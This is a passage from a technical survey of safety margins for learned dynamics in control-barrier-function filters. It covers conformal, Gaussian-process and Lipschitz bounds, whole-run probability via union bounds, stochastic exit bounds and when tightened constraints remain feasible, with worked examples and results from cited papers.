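Adapting the margin also has a drawback when the errors are exchangeable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, explain that a constant step size keeps moving the margin even after it reaches the right value, so the probability of a miss at each step keeps fluctuating. They prove that an algorithm can control the long-run miss rate and still match the accuracy of split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, if it allows the long-run rate to deviate from its target by about 1/√T. Their algorithm uses the ordinary conformal margin and overrides it only when the number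 of misses would otherwise leave the permitted range.

### Random features with an adaptive margin

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, use an adaptive conformal margin while a robot learns its dynamics. Their method, SafeCARL, adds a learned residual to a nominal model:

d(x, u) = ωᵀ[u₁φ₁(x) + … + u_mφ_m(x) + φ_{m+1}(x)].

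Each φᵢ is a list of 100 sines and cosines of random combinations of the state variables. These random Fourier features stay fixed, and the program learns only the weights ω. It fits them to data from earlier episodes by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. This means solving a 100 × 100 linear system, however much data the robot has collected.

Zhou and colleagues use an adaptive conformal quantile S of the model's prediction errors as the margin, rather than its standard deviation, because a model with so few features can become overconfident where it has no data. Each error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual next values of h. The filter subtracts S in the tightened barrier condition.

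S is a constant while the filter chooses an action, and the predicted state is linear in that action, so the filter solves a convex problem if h is concave. h is concave for the rounded safe sets in the experiments, but the problem would not be convex for a robot driving around a pillar.

A planner proposes the actions by simulating 500 random action sequences and favouring those with low cost. In each episode, it uses weights drawn at random near the fitted ones, which encourages the robot to explore.

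The word "certifiable" in the title refers to a theorem about a single step. If the error is at most S with probability 1 − α, an action that passes the tightened condition also satisfies the true one with probability at least 1 − α. But the proof relies on adaptive conformal prediction for the error bound's probability, and that method guarantees only a long-run frequency. Split conformal prediction could guarantee the single-step probability if the errors were exchangeable, but Zhou and colleagues point out that online learning easily violates that assumption. The theorem also does not show that any action passes the tightened condition.

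The experiments tested the method on a cart balancing a pole and on a drone flying in three dimensions. The nominal model had the wrong masses and pole length for the cart. For the drone, it had the wrong mass and left out the wind. The target miss rate was 2 per cent. A run counted as safe only if h stayed positive in all its training episodes.

| Method | Cart: safe runs out of 100 | Drone: safe runs out of 100 |
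|---|---|---|
| Learning without a barrier condition | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier condition without a margin | 19 | 0 |
| Barrier condition with conformal margin | 100 | 98 |

The last two rows differ only in the margin, so they are good evidence that the margin prevented violations. The violations without it were small, however. The lowest value of h in a run averaged −0.013 for the cart and −0.029 for the drone, on a scale where h = 1 at the centre of the safe set. The experiments do not compare the adaptive margin with a fixed one, so they do not show whether adaptation helped.

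The drone failed in 2 per cent of runs, which matches the target only by coincidence because the target applies to single steps.

The filter took about 0.4 milliseconds to solve. With ordinary random features, which do not keep the model linear in the action, it took 2.5 milliseconds for the cart and 3.3 milliseconds for the drone.

### Distance to the nearest data point

A deterministic bound can cover every step if its assumptions hold. Suppose the model's error in predicting the next h can change by at most L for each metre the robot moves. If the error was e at the nearest data point, a distance r away, the error now is at most

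e + Lr.

L is a Lipschitz constant of the error. If e is 0.05 metres at 10 metres from the wall and L is 0.3, the margin is 0.20 at 9.5 metres and 0.35 at 9. If the model predicts a level floor, the robot may approach the wall at up to 1.4 metres per second from 9 metres. If the true constant is 0.8, the error at 9 metres could be 0.85, and an action that passes the test could violate the barrier condition.

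The error's Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the real system's and the model's. A designer can compute or limit the model's constant, but must know or estimate the real system's. The steepest slope between recorded points is a natural estimate. Without noise, it is never too high, but it can be too low because the data may miss the place where the system changes fastest.

The bound also needs dense data, and the number of points required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of sampled states in MIND-SIS.

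In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) seek a tighter bound by following the error through the parts of a network. Their network, K-DAREK, passes each input through its own small ReLU network and adds the results to form a set of features. Splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots, then turn the features into a prediction. K-DAREK takes its knots from the training data, so the program can measure the error at each knot.

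The bound on the prediction error has two parts. The first, for the splines, combines the measured errors at the knots with a limit on how far the real function can bend between them. The second, for the ReLU networks, multiplies the distance from each input to its nearest recorded value by a Lipschitz constant. During training, the program rescales the weights to keep the networks' own Lipschitz constants below chosen limits.

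The nearest recorded values of different inputs can come from different data points. If the robot has data at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the second part is zero at (0, 1), even though the nearest data point is one unit away. The bound therefore also depends on the real function splitting into parts as the method assumes.

The method needs Lipschitz constants for the real function and for one of its higher derivatives. Ataei and colleagues estimate these from the training data and divide the first equally between the two parts of the network. They tested what happens when the constant is too low, using noisy samples of 10 cos(x):

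| Constant used, as a share of the full value (%) | True values outside the bound (%) | Average width of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 8.98 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 44.5 | 0.52 |

The prediction error was almost the same in all three cases, so a designer could not detect the mistake by checking the network's accuracy. Ataei and colleagues attribute the 1.5 per cent in the first row to noise.

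A bound can also avoid violations by being too wide to be useful. In a test on cos(x) with 1,000 data points, K-DAREK had no violations and a typical prediction error of about 0.03. But its bound was 2.07 wide on average, and cos(x) only varies between −1 and 1. A Gaussian process gave a far narrower interval, but it missed the true value 36 per cent of the time.

Ataei and colleagues also used the bound in a barrier filter for a simulated vehicle that had to learn how the vehicles around it behaved. They report that K-DAREK reduced the average collision rate from 1.8 to 1.1 per cent. If the bounds and barrier function had been valid and a permitted action had been available at every step, there should have been no collisions, so at least one of these conditions must have failed.

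### A margin that shrinks as the weights converge

Sweatland, Patil and Dixon (2024), in *Adaptive Deep Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, bound the error in the network's weights instead of the error in its predictions. Their network learns the drift f(x) while the machine runs, without pretraining. Like Fan and colleagues, they assume the designer knows the effect of the action, g(x), exactly.

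The program cannot measure f directly, so a separate estimator infers it from the machine's motion. The network then adjusts its weights to match that estimate. Sweatland and colleagues compare these weights with ideal ones, which would give the best fit. They prove that the distance between the two is at most a value χ(t), where

χ(t)² = a e^(−bt) + c(1 − e^(−bt)),

unless a fixed limit on the distance is smaller. The constants a, b and c depend on the starting error, the learning settings and the network's approximation error. The margin is

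‖∇h(x)·J‖(χ(t) + c₁),

where J describes how the prediction changes with the weights and c₁ bounds the remaining approximation error. For example, let a = 4, b = 1 per second, c = 0.25 and c₁ = 0.1, and suppose that ‖∇h(x)·J‖ stays at 0.5. The margin is then 1.05 at the start, 0.49 after two seconds and 0.31 after five, and it never falls below 0.30. It shrinks with time, even in states the machine has not visited.

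In a cruise control simulation, an unmodelled force could accelerate the car at up to 30 metres per second squared, about three times gravity. A filter that ignored this force let the gap settle 3.15 metres below the required distance. A filter with a fixed worst-case margin kept the gap 8.81 metres above the required distance. The adaptive filter kept it 1.27 metres above, so it was also safe but much less cautious.

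A learned model can also predict the state when the sensors stop working. In a second simulation, Sweatland and colleagues switched off the state measurements for one second twice per run. The filter widened its margin as the possible prediction error grew, and the system stayed in the safe set in all 150 runs. With a filter based on a disturbance observer, the system spent an average of 0.36 seconds per run outside that set.

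The designer must supply several constants for the proof, including bounds on the size of the ideal weights, the approximation error, and how fast f can change along the machine's path. The designer must also know a region around the ideal weights in which the fitting problem has a single best solution. Sweatland and colleagues assume all of these are known. For the 122-weight network in the cruise simulation, they list the learning settings but not the values of these bounds. A designer who has never observed f would find the bounds hard to justify, and if they are too small, the margin can shrink faster than the error.

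## What a one-step probability says about a whole training run

Statistical margins come with a percentage, such as 95 per cent for two standard deviations. This is usually the chance that one check is right, not the chance that the robot stays in the safe set throughout training, which can involve a million checks.

### Pointwise, uniform and whole-run claims

Three different claims can carry the same probability 1 − δ:

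- A pointwise claim concerns one given state and action. The model's error there is within the margin with probability 1 − δ.
- A uniform claim concerns all of them together. With probability 1 − δ, the error is within the margin at every state and action, however much data the program has.
- A whole-run claim concerns the outcome. With probability 1 − δ, the system stays in the safe set for T steps.

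If the warehouse could have any of 100 equally likely floors and the robot checks its margin at 20 places, a pointwise claim of 95 per cent means that the margin fails on five floors at each place. If those are a different five each time, the margin fails somewhere on every floor. Under a uniform claim of 95 per cent, the margin holds everywhere on the same 95 floors. Every passed check on those floors is correct, so the robot stays safe for any number of steps, provided that h is valid and some action always passes.

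Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured how much the two kinds of claim can differ. They generated 100 random functions, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the Gaussian process mean over a whole interval. On average, the function went outside this range for 27 per cent of the data sets. The rate varied greatly between functions, so the average is a poor estimate of the rate for any one function.

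They also tested a program that searches for the best input to an unknown function while avoiding inputs where the function's value is unsafe. With a multiplier of 2, it tried an unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With a multiplier from a valid uniform bound, it never tried one, but that bound used the function's true norm, which a real user would not know. The functions were not drawn from the Gaussian process prior, so some of the failures may come from a poor prior rather than from treating a bound for one point as if it held at all points.

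### A hundred steps and a million steps

At 50 steps per second, with one check per step, two seconds of driving involves 100 checks. If each check is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

The union bound gives a way to choose a stricter margin. The chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the chances at each step, however the errors depend on one another. To keep the total below 5 per cent over T steps, it is enough to allow each step a miss probability of 0.05/T. For normally distributed errors, where only an over-optimistic prediction counts as a miss, this gives:

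| Steps | Miss probability per step | Multiplier | Speed limit at 10 metres (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.29 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.42 | 1.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.33 | 0.97 |

The last column is for the warehouse robot with a predicted floor effect of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the bound has to cover a million steps instead of one, the robot loses only 0.37 metres per second, because the tails of a normal distribution thin out so quickly. Without the assumption of normality, the loss would be impractically large. Cantelli's inequality, which Dhiman and colleagues used for a similar purpose, would require a multiplier of about 4,470.

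Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2018), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, applied the union bound to a whole learning run. They collect data along N trajectories and allow each one a risk of δ/N, so the total risk is at most δ if the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct. Within a trajectory, adding up the risk at every point would overestimate the total, since neighbouring points tend to fail together. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) instead uses the probability that the safety value drops below its threshold anywhere along the trajectory.

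The sum is also valid only if each miss probability is correct for the state the robot actually reaches. Suppose a program refits its Gaussian process only between episodes, and the robot reaches 9 metres sooner than predicted. The early arrival is evidence that the floor is steep there too, but the model will not use it until the episode ends. A miss probability that was correct for a state chosen in advance is now too low. Refitting after every step solves this if the prior is right.

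### When errors depend on one another

The 0.6 per cent figure assumed independent errors, but a model's errors rarely are. If the robot repeats one action in the same place 100 times, and neither the model nor the floor changes, the model's error is the same each time, so the chance that all 100 checks are right is 95 per cent.

Dependence between errors can also raise the chance of at least one miss. With 20 steps and a 5 per cent miss probability at each, that chance is 64 per cent if the errors are independent. It is 100 per cent if two misses never occur in the same run, as in the example of the 100 floors.

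Errors that persist also do more damage when they occur. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Problem of Reformulating Systems with Uncertain Dynamics*, criticized methods that replace a fixed unknown parameter with fresh random noise at every instant. In one of their examples, the state x follows dx/dt = θx + u, where θ is fixed but unknown, with a standard deviation of 1. The controller applies u = −(θ̄ + 1)x, where θ̄ is the mean of θ. If θ exceeds its mean by more than 1, which happens in 16 per cent of draws, x grows without limit. If fresh noise replaces the uncertainty in θ, x converges to zero with probability 1. We can therefore conclude little about the real system from a proof about the noisy version. Lew and colleagues include the Bayesian controller of Fan and colleagues among the methods whose guarantees may not apply to the real system.

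On the other hand, the system can miss a barrier condition and still stay in the safe set. At 10 metres from the wall, h = 8 and the condition requires the next value to be at least 6. If the floor carries the robot 0.3 metres further than the margin allowed, h falls to 5.7, which breaks the condition but is still safe. At h = 0.1, the same error would put the robot outside the safe set. The 0.6 per cent is therefore the chance that all 100 checks are correct, not the chance that the robot stays safe, which also depends on the size of the errors and the distance to the edge.

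### The missing step in the RL-CBF lemma

According to Cheng and colleagues' safety lemma for RL-CBF, if their program needs no slack anywhere in the safe set, the set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ. For this part, the proof is a single sentence that cites the definition of a barrier function and the Gaussian process interval

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ μ(x) + βσ(x).

They give this interval a confidence of 95 per cent for β = 2, which is the normal distribution's figure for a single state. Forward invariance requires the interval to hold at every state the system visits, and again each time the program refits the model during training. The proof does not show that the interval holds at all these states together, and a pointwise interval alone is not enough to establish this.

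The gap between a one-step probability and safety over a whole training run is a little smaller than it looks, because only over-optimistic predictions are dangerous. With a margin of two standard deviations, the probability of avoiding such an error at a single state is 97.7 per cent. Over 100 independent steps, however, the probability of avoiding one throughout is only about 10 per cent. The lack of violations in two simulated tasks does not establish that a whole training run will be safe.

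One repair is to set the number of steps in advance and use the union bound, which requires a multiplier of about 5.3 for a million steps. Another is to use a uniform bound, as Castañeda and colleagues did in their 2022 paper, so that the risk does not grow with the length of the run. They note that their invariance result depends on the bound being uniform rather than pointwise.

This requires assuming, as discussed with the multiplier β, that the residual has a known maximum norm in the kernel's function space. As *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* explains, the smoothest function through a finite set of exact measurements has a norm no larger than the true function's norm. The data therefore give only a lower limit, which can disprove an assumed maximum but not confirm it. The paper's estimator extrapolates from how that limit grows as the samples get denser,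 but it does not cover the squared exponential kernel, which many of these filters use.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimated the norm from data with statistical guarantees and used it to tune reinforcement learning policies, including one for a real pendulum. Yet the superconvergence paper, which Tokmak co-wrote, concludes that no reliable method with a solid theoretical foundation existed before it. Some authors leave the problem to the user. *Constraint-Guided Online Data Selection for Scalable Data-Driven Safety Filters* (2023), for example, assumes that the designer has already chosen and verified suitable assumptions and the corresponding multiplier.

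Castañeda and colleagues' lemma also assumes that no measurement error exceeds σₙ, but the regression formulas in the same paper treat σₙ as the standard deviation of normal noise. Such noise exceeds σₙ about a third of the time.

Requiring the error bound to hold at every state does not by itself make it wide. A Bayesian alternative places a grid over the state space, applies the union bound to the grid points, and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) gives a Lipschitz-based bound that needs less prior knowledge than earlier ones. For a drone with twelve state variables and 100 grid values for each, the grid has 10²⁴ points. If the errors are normal, a multiplier of about 10.5 on the standard deviation covers them all with 95 per cent probability for one data set, before the allowance for the gaps.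 The Bayesian method works only if the prior is right.

### Bounding the chance of leaving the safe set

All these bounds concern the model's error, but random noise in the system can rule out a guarantee over unlimited time even when the model is perfect. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives the example of a system whose next state is the action plus standard normal noise, and whose safe set runs from −1 to 1. Even with the best action, zero, each step has a 32 per cent chance of ending outside the set. The paper therefore bounds the K-step exit probability, the chance of leaving the safe set at any time within K steps.

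*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) introduces PECTS, a learning method built around this idea. PECTS learns both a dynamics model and a barrier function, h, from scratch. A simulated laser scanner labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and a neural network learns h from the labels. An ensemble of networks learns the dynamics, with each member predicting a mean and a variance for every state variable.

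At every control step, a planner tries out many action sequences, looking 25 or 40 steps ahead. It simulates each sequence several times, picking a random ensemble member for each simulated step. Every such step must satisfy

h(predicted mean) − L√(sum of predicted variances) ≥ (1 − η)h(x),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of h, which the network's design keeps at or below 1. When a simulation fails the test, the planner replaces the actions up to that point with ones that passed. It then executes the first action of the best sequence it has found.

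The margin in this test ensures that the average next value of h meets the barrier condition if the chosen ensemble member is right. Individual outcomes can still fall short, so the safety claim depends on the exit probability. Cosner and colleagues bound it by following the quantity

Wₖ = (1 − η)ᴷh(x₀) − (1 − η)ᴷ⁻ᵏh(xₖ).

It starts at zero, and if the condition holds on average, it never rises on average. If the system leaves the safe set, Wₖ must have risen above (1 − η)ᴷh(x₀), and only noise can push it that far. Let σ be the largest standard deviation of the next h, and D the furthest that h can fall below its average in one step. Freedman's inequality, a result about sums of random shocks of limited size, then gives

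exit probability ≤ (ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) · e^λ,

with λ = (1 − η)ᴷh(x₀)/D and ξ = σ√K/D.

In PECTS h always lies between −1 and 1, so D = 2 is a valid choice. It is also a very poor one, because the noise typically changes h by about 0.001 per step. Kaypak and colleagues proved a version that allows a smaller D and adds K times the probability that a single step exceeds it. For normal noise, the added term is at most K exp(−D²/(2σ²)). They also replaced K in ξ with a smaller sum. For their simulated car, with h = 0.1 at the start and η = 0.05, the formulas give these limits on the exit probability:

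| Horizon | With D = 2 (%) | With normal tails (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps (0.5 seconds) | 91 | 0.1 |
| 50 steps (1 second) | 98 | 37 |
| 100 steps (2 seconds) | 99.9 | 99 |

The new version is a real improvement at half a second but almost useless at two seconds. The barrier condition lets h shrink by 5 per cent per step, so after 100 steps it could be 0.0006, less than the noise of a single step. The car may never come that close to the edge, but the bound must allow for that possibility. Episodes in these experiments last up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Joining forty 25-step bounds to cover 1,000 steps would not help, because each holds only if h starts at 0.1 or more, which the condition does not ensure.

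The bounds that Kaypak and colleagues plotted for one episode follow the same pattern. They computed these bounds from the true noise distribution, which a robot would not know.

Other methods avoid the shrinking factor. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a function that is low at the starting states, high at unsafe ones, and falls on average at every step. If such a function is never negative, starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 per cent. But this bound holds only if the function falls on average under the true dynamics, and for some systems no such function exists. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) derives one-step conditions that directly control the long-term probability of safety.

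### From the learned condition to the true one

The exit bound requires the barrier condition to hold for the real system, while the planner checks it on a learned model. PECTS comes with a proposition that connects the two. Suppose the true average next state is within ε₁ of the ensemble member's prediction, and the true spread exceeds the predicted spread by at most ε₂. If the action passes the planner's test with an amount ν to spare, then

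average next h ≥ (1 − η)h(x) + ν − L(ε₁ + ε₂).

The true condition therefore holds whenever ν is at least L(ε₁ + ε₂). With L = 1, ε₁ = 0.002 and ε₂ = 0.001, the action must pass by a margin of at least 0.003. This margin is substantial at h = 0.1, where the condition allows h to fall by only 0.005.

But the planner accepts any action with ν ≥ 0. Training encourages a surplus at the states and actions the robot has visited but does not enforce one elsewhere. The two error limits must also hold at every step of the horizon, so the proposition needs something close to a uniform claim about the model. Kaypak and colleagues do not estimate either limit. The bound on leaving the safe set is proved only for systems that meet the condition, and nobody has shown that the trained robots do.

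The experimental results are better than the theory. Kaypak and colleagues tested three simulated vehicles on two tasks, driving in a circle between walls and reaching a goal among obstacles. They trained five policies for each combination of vehicle and task and ran each policy for 200 episodes, or 1,000 episodes per combination. PECTS had no unsafe episodes in any of the six combinations. If the episodes were independent, 1,000 safe ones would rule out a failure rate above about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But they came from only five training runs per combination, so they are weaker evidence about how a policy from a sixth run would behave.

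The most informative baseline used a similar planner with a learned safety classifier in place of the barrier condition. It was also completely safe in five of the six combinations, but in the sixth, where the car drove in a circle, it failed in 10.5 per cent of episodes. Only that combination therefore provides evidence that the barrier condition made PECTS safer. All these figures are for trained policies and exclude the 500 earlier training episodes, when the planner sometimes found no sequence that passed.

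### What no margin covers

Some failures lie outside all of these probabilities, however large the multiplier.

The barrier function may be invalid, though Cheng et al. and Castañeda et al. both assume it is valid. PECTS learns the barrier function h, and its bound applies to the real obstacles only if the learned safe set lies inside the true one.

A Gaussian process, like an ensemble, gives wrong predictions if the state leaves out the robot's load. Suppose the floor's effect is −0.2 when the robot is empty and −1.0 when it carries a load. With equal amounts of data from both, a Gaussian process predicts −0.6 and treats the difference as measurement noise. After 400 measurements in one place, the prediction's standard deviation is about 0.02, so a margin of two standard deviations is 0.04, while the error on every loaded drive is 0.4. Adding the noise to the margin would cover these two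 loads, but not a much heavier one.

The assumed noise distribution may also be wrong. If errors are normal, a margin of 5.33 standard deviations gives one miss in 20 million steps. If they follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, the same margin gives about one miss in 740 steps, or about 1,300 in a million. A few thousand test steps could easily be too few to tell which distribution is right.

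Even a correct probability has to be judged against how often the system will run. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that 99.9 per cent safety is not enough for cars when millions are on the road. That level of safety would leave about 1,000 unsafe cars in a fleet of one million. They search for a range of network weights for which every possible run is safe and discard any weights outside it, but their proof requires known dynamics.

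## When no action satisfies the tightened condition

A tightened barrier condition protects the system only if at least one action satisfies it. If the actions affect h and the motors have no limits, the original condition always has a solution, because a hard enough push in the right direction satisfies it. Subtracting a margin can remove every solution, even with unlimited motors, because a harder push can also make the prediction less certain and so increase the margin.

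### When a harder push enlarges the margin

With a GP margin that depends on the action, the tightened condition is a second-order cone constraint. Castañeda and colleagues write it as

‖Qu + r‖ ≤ wu + v.

The right side is the prediction and the left side is the margin:

- v is the predicted drift part of dh/dt plus γ(h). If it is negative, the system needs a correction.
- w is the predicted effect of each unit of action on dh/dt.
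- r is the uncertainty about the drift part, and its length is the margin when the action is zero.
- Q describes how the margin changes with the action.

Suppose there is a single action, with w = 1 and v = −1. Without a margin, any u ≥ 1 passes. Now let the drift margin be 0.5 and the action margin 0.6 per unit of u. If the two errors are independent, the condition becomes

√(0.5² + 0.6²u²) ≤ u − 1,

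and u must be at least about 2.69. A motor with a limit of 2 has no permitted action, although an action of 1 would be enough if the prediction were exact. With an action margin of 1.2, no u works at all, because the margin is always more than 1.2|u| and the prediction is always less than u.

The result is very different if v = 1, so that the system needs no correction:

| Action margin per unit of u | Permitted actions if v = −1 | Permitted actions if v = 1 |
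|---|---|---|
| 0 | u ≥ 1.5 | u ≥ −0.5 |
| 0.3 | u ≥ 1.72 | u ≥ −0.48 |
| 0.6 | u ≥ 2.69 | u ≥ −0.44 |
| 0.9 | u ≥ 10.1 | u ≥ −0.39 |
| 1.2 | none | −0.35 ≤ u ≤ 4.89 |

In the last column, u = 0 always passes because the drift margin of 0.5 is smaller than v. A robot with a very uncertain model of its own motors can therefore pass every check for a long time, and the problem appears only when the robot needs a correction.

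### The feasibility theorem

Castañeda and colleagues worked out exactly when the constraint has a solution, which is the question of pointwise feasibility. They start with a condition that must hold if any action passes:

[v w] C⁻¹ [v w]ᵀ ≥ β².

C is the GP's covariance matrix for the drift and action parts of dh/dt. The left side measures how far the predictions v and w are from zero, relative to their uncertainty. If the condition fails, the margin of error includes models in which v and w are both zero or slightly to either side of zero. For every action, one of those models predicts a violation.

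In the one-action example, with an action margin of q, the condition is (v/0.5)² + (1/q)² ≥ 1. If q = 1.2 and v = 0.1, the left side is 0.73, so no action passes. If v = −1, the left side is 4.7, which meets the condition, but still no action passes. The condition is necessary for an action to pass but not sufficient, because squaring v treats a shortfall the same as a surplus of equal size.

A sufficient condition is that, in some direction, control over h grows faster than the uncertainty. To test this, the program computes the matrix

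F = QᵀQ − wᵀw

and its smallest eigenvalue, λ. For a unit step in some direction, F gives the squared growth of the margin minus the squared growth of the prediction. If λ is negative, the prediction grows faster in at least one direction, and a large enough push that way satisfies the constraint. In the example, λ = q² − 1, which is −0.64 for an action margin of 0.6 and 0.44 for a margin of 1.2. Put another way, λ is negative exactly when w is more than β standard deviations from zero, so the data must make it clear that the actions affect h at all.

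When there are several actions, the eigenvector for λ gives a suitable direction. A weak action with a well-known effect can be a better safeguard than a strong one with an uncertain effect. Suppose the robot gains a second action with half the predicted effect, 0.5 per unit, but an action margin of only 0.2. The first action still has a margin of 1.2 and cannot correct the robot alone. Now λ is −0.48, and the eigenvector uses about 1.8 units of the second action for each unit of the first. The robot could also correct itself with the second action alone, at 3.83 units or more.

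The full theorem covers the remaining cases. Some action satisfies the constraint if and only if the necessary condition holds and one of the following is true:

1. λ < 0.
2. λ > 0 and v − wF⁻¹(Qᵀr − wᵀv) ≥ 0.
3. λ = 0 and v − w(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀr > 0.

The margin ‖Qu + r‖, plotted over the space of actions, is a bowl whose sides straighten into a cone, and the prediction wu + v is a plane. An action satisfies the tightened condition if the plane is at or above the bowl at that action.

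If λ is negative, the plane is steeper than the side of the bowl in some direction. It eventually stays above the bowl in that direction, so the permitted region is unbounded and its edge is a hyperbola. If λ is positive, the bowl is steeper in every direction. The plane can then be above the bowl only in a bounded region, whose edge is an ellipse, and it may lie entirely below the bowl. If λ is zero, the plane runs parallel to the side of the bowl in one direction, and the edge is a parabola.

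Cases 2 and 3 each need an extra inequality to exclude false solutions introduced by squaring both sides of the constraint in the proof. For example, with u = 0 and v = −1, squaring turns the false statement 0.5 ≤ −1 into the true statement 0.25 ≤ 1.

If the drift and action errors are independent, the inequality in case 2 reduces to v ≥ 0 and the one in case 3 to v > 0. The filter then has a permitted action only where the model predicts that no correction is needed. Castañeda and colleagues (2022) warn that this feasibility is fragile, because the system may later reach a state that needs a correction. In this situation, they write, the filter can guarantee the barrier condition only as the action tends to zero.

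That description is a little too narrow, because the errors may be correlated. In the earlier GP example, one almost noise-free measurement at u = 1 fixes the sum of the drift and action effects but not each one separately. With β = 2, v = −1 and w = 1.2, λ is 0.56, yet actions from about 0.92 to 1.93 pass, because the robot has in effect already tried this correction. The warning still applies, because if v fell to −3 in the same place, no action would pass.

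The theorem places no limit on the size of actions and covers one barrier condition at a time. It applies only to the current state, so it does not establish recursive feasibility, meaning that some action will still satisfy the condition at each later state. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to systems where the action affects h only through a higher derivative, such as a robot whose motors set its acceleration.

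### Seven episodes of cruise control

For the heavy car with the over-optimistic braking model, travelling at 20 metres per second with h = 0, the nominal model requires about 5,300 newtons of braking. Suppose the filter has no data, its drift margin is negligible, and its action margin is half the predicted effect of the brakes. The filter then requires 10,600 newtons, which is what the car actually needs. If the action margin is 90 per cent of the predicted effect, the filter requires 53,000 newtons. λ is still negative, but that force would slow the car at 16 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. At 100 per cent, no braking force satisfies the tightened condition.

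Castañeda and colleagues collected their data in episodes. They first ran the nominal controller until the car violated the distance constraint, then fitted a GP to the data from that run. Next they drove with the GP-based filter, stopping the run if the car became unsafe or no action satisfied the filter's condition. They added the new data after each run and repeated the process until the filter had a permitted action throughout a run.

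This took seven episodes and 189 data points, and solving took 7.4 ± 4.2 milliseconds per step. The region of speeds and distances with a permitted action grew as data accumulated.

In every run that failed, the filter ran out of permitted actions before the car became unsafe. This is encouraging, because infeasibility served as a warning. A simulation can end at that point, but a real car would still be approaching the one in front and would need some other controller to brake.

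The method also began with a run that violated safety. That run probably supplied useful braking data, since the nominal filter braked as the gap closed, though not hard enough. The experiment shows that a GP filter can recover good performance from data of this kind, but not that the car could have obtained the data safely.

In two later simulations of cruise control, controllers without suitable data were left with no safe action, even though they updated their models regularly. Castañeda and colleagues (2022) started one controller with no data and let it take measurements at regular intervals. λ soon became positive. When the car came close enough to need braking, the program had no solution, and the car violated the constraint. *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure after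 about six seconds.

### A ratio that restores the quadratic program

Lederer and colleagues replace the eigenvalue test with a ratio. They consider systems with a single action whose effect on the state has a known direction and an unknown strength g(x), which is always positive. For a car, g would depend on the mass. A GP predicts g with mean μ_g and standard deviation σ_g, and their condition is

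μ_g(x) / (βσ_g(x)) > 1.

The condition requires μ_g − βσ_g, the lowest plausible value of the motor's strength g, to be above zero. With one action, this is the same idea as λ < 0. In the scalar example, the ratio is 1.67 for an action margin of 0.6 and 0.83 for a margin of 1.2.

They also add the drift and action margins together instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The example becomes

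0.5 + 0.6|u| ≤ u + v.

The absolute value still prevents this from being a single linear constraint. But if the ratio is above 1, the sign of u that matters is known in advance. With v = −1, only a positive u can provide the needed correction, so replacing |u| with u gives 0.4u ≥ 1.5, or u ≥ 3.75. With v = 1, every positive u passes, so only negative values need a limit, and replacing |u| with −u gives u ≥ −0.31. Either way, one linear inequality remains, and the filter is again a quadratic program.

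This condition is stricter than the second-order cone version, requiring 3.75 instead of 2.69. But a quadratic program usually takes less computation to solve, and with one action the answer has an explicit formula. Cheng and colleagues also obtained a quadratic program from a GP, but they assumed that the residual does not depend on the action.

The ratio alone does not guarantee that a solution exists at states where the action barely affects h. If the action has no effect on h at some state and the original condition holds there with equality, adding any margin makes the condition fail. Lederer and colleagues therefore assume that the original condition holds with slack wherever the effect is small. A designer can often ensure this by choosing a steeper γ, unless these states are on the boundary of the safe set, where γ(h) is zero regardless of slope.

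Motor limits require a ratio well above 1. In the example with v = −1, the smallest permitted action is 1.5/(1 − q), where q is the action margin:

| Ratio | Action margin | Smallest permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 151.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 9 |
| 1.67 | 0.6 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 |

A motor with a limit of 2 therefore needs a ratio of at least 4. Lederer and colleagues derive a general bound, under which the required motor strength approaches infinity as the ratio approaches 1. Their results extend to several actions if each acts on its own part of the system, and each action then needs its own ratio. They leave more general systems to future work.

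### How much model error is tolerable

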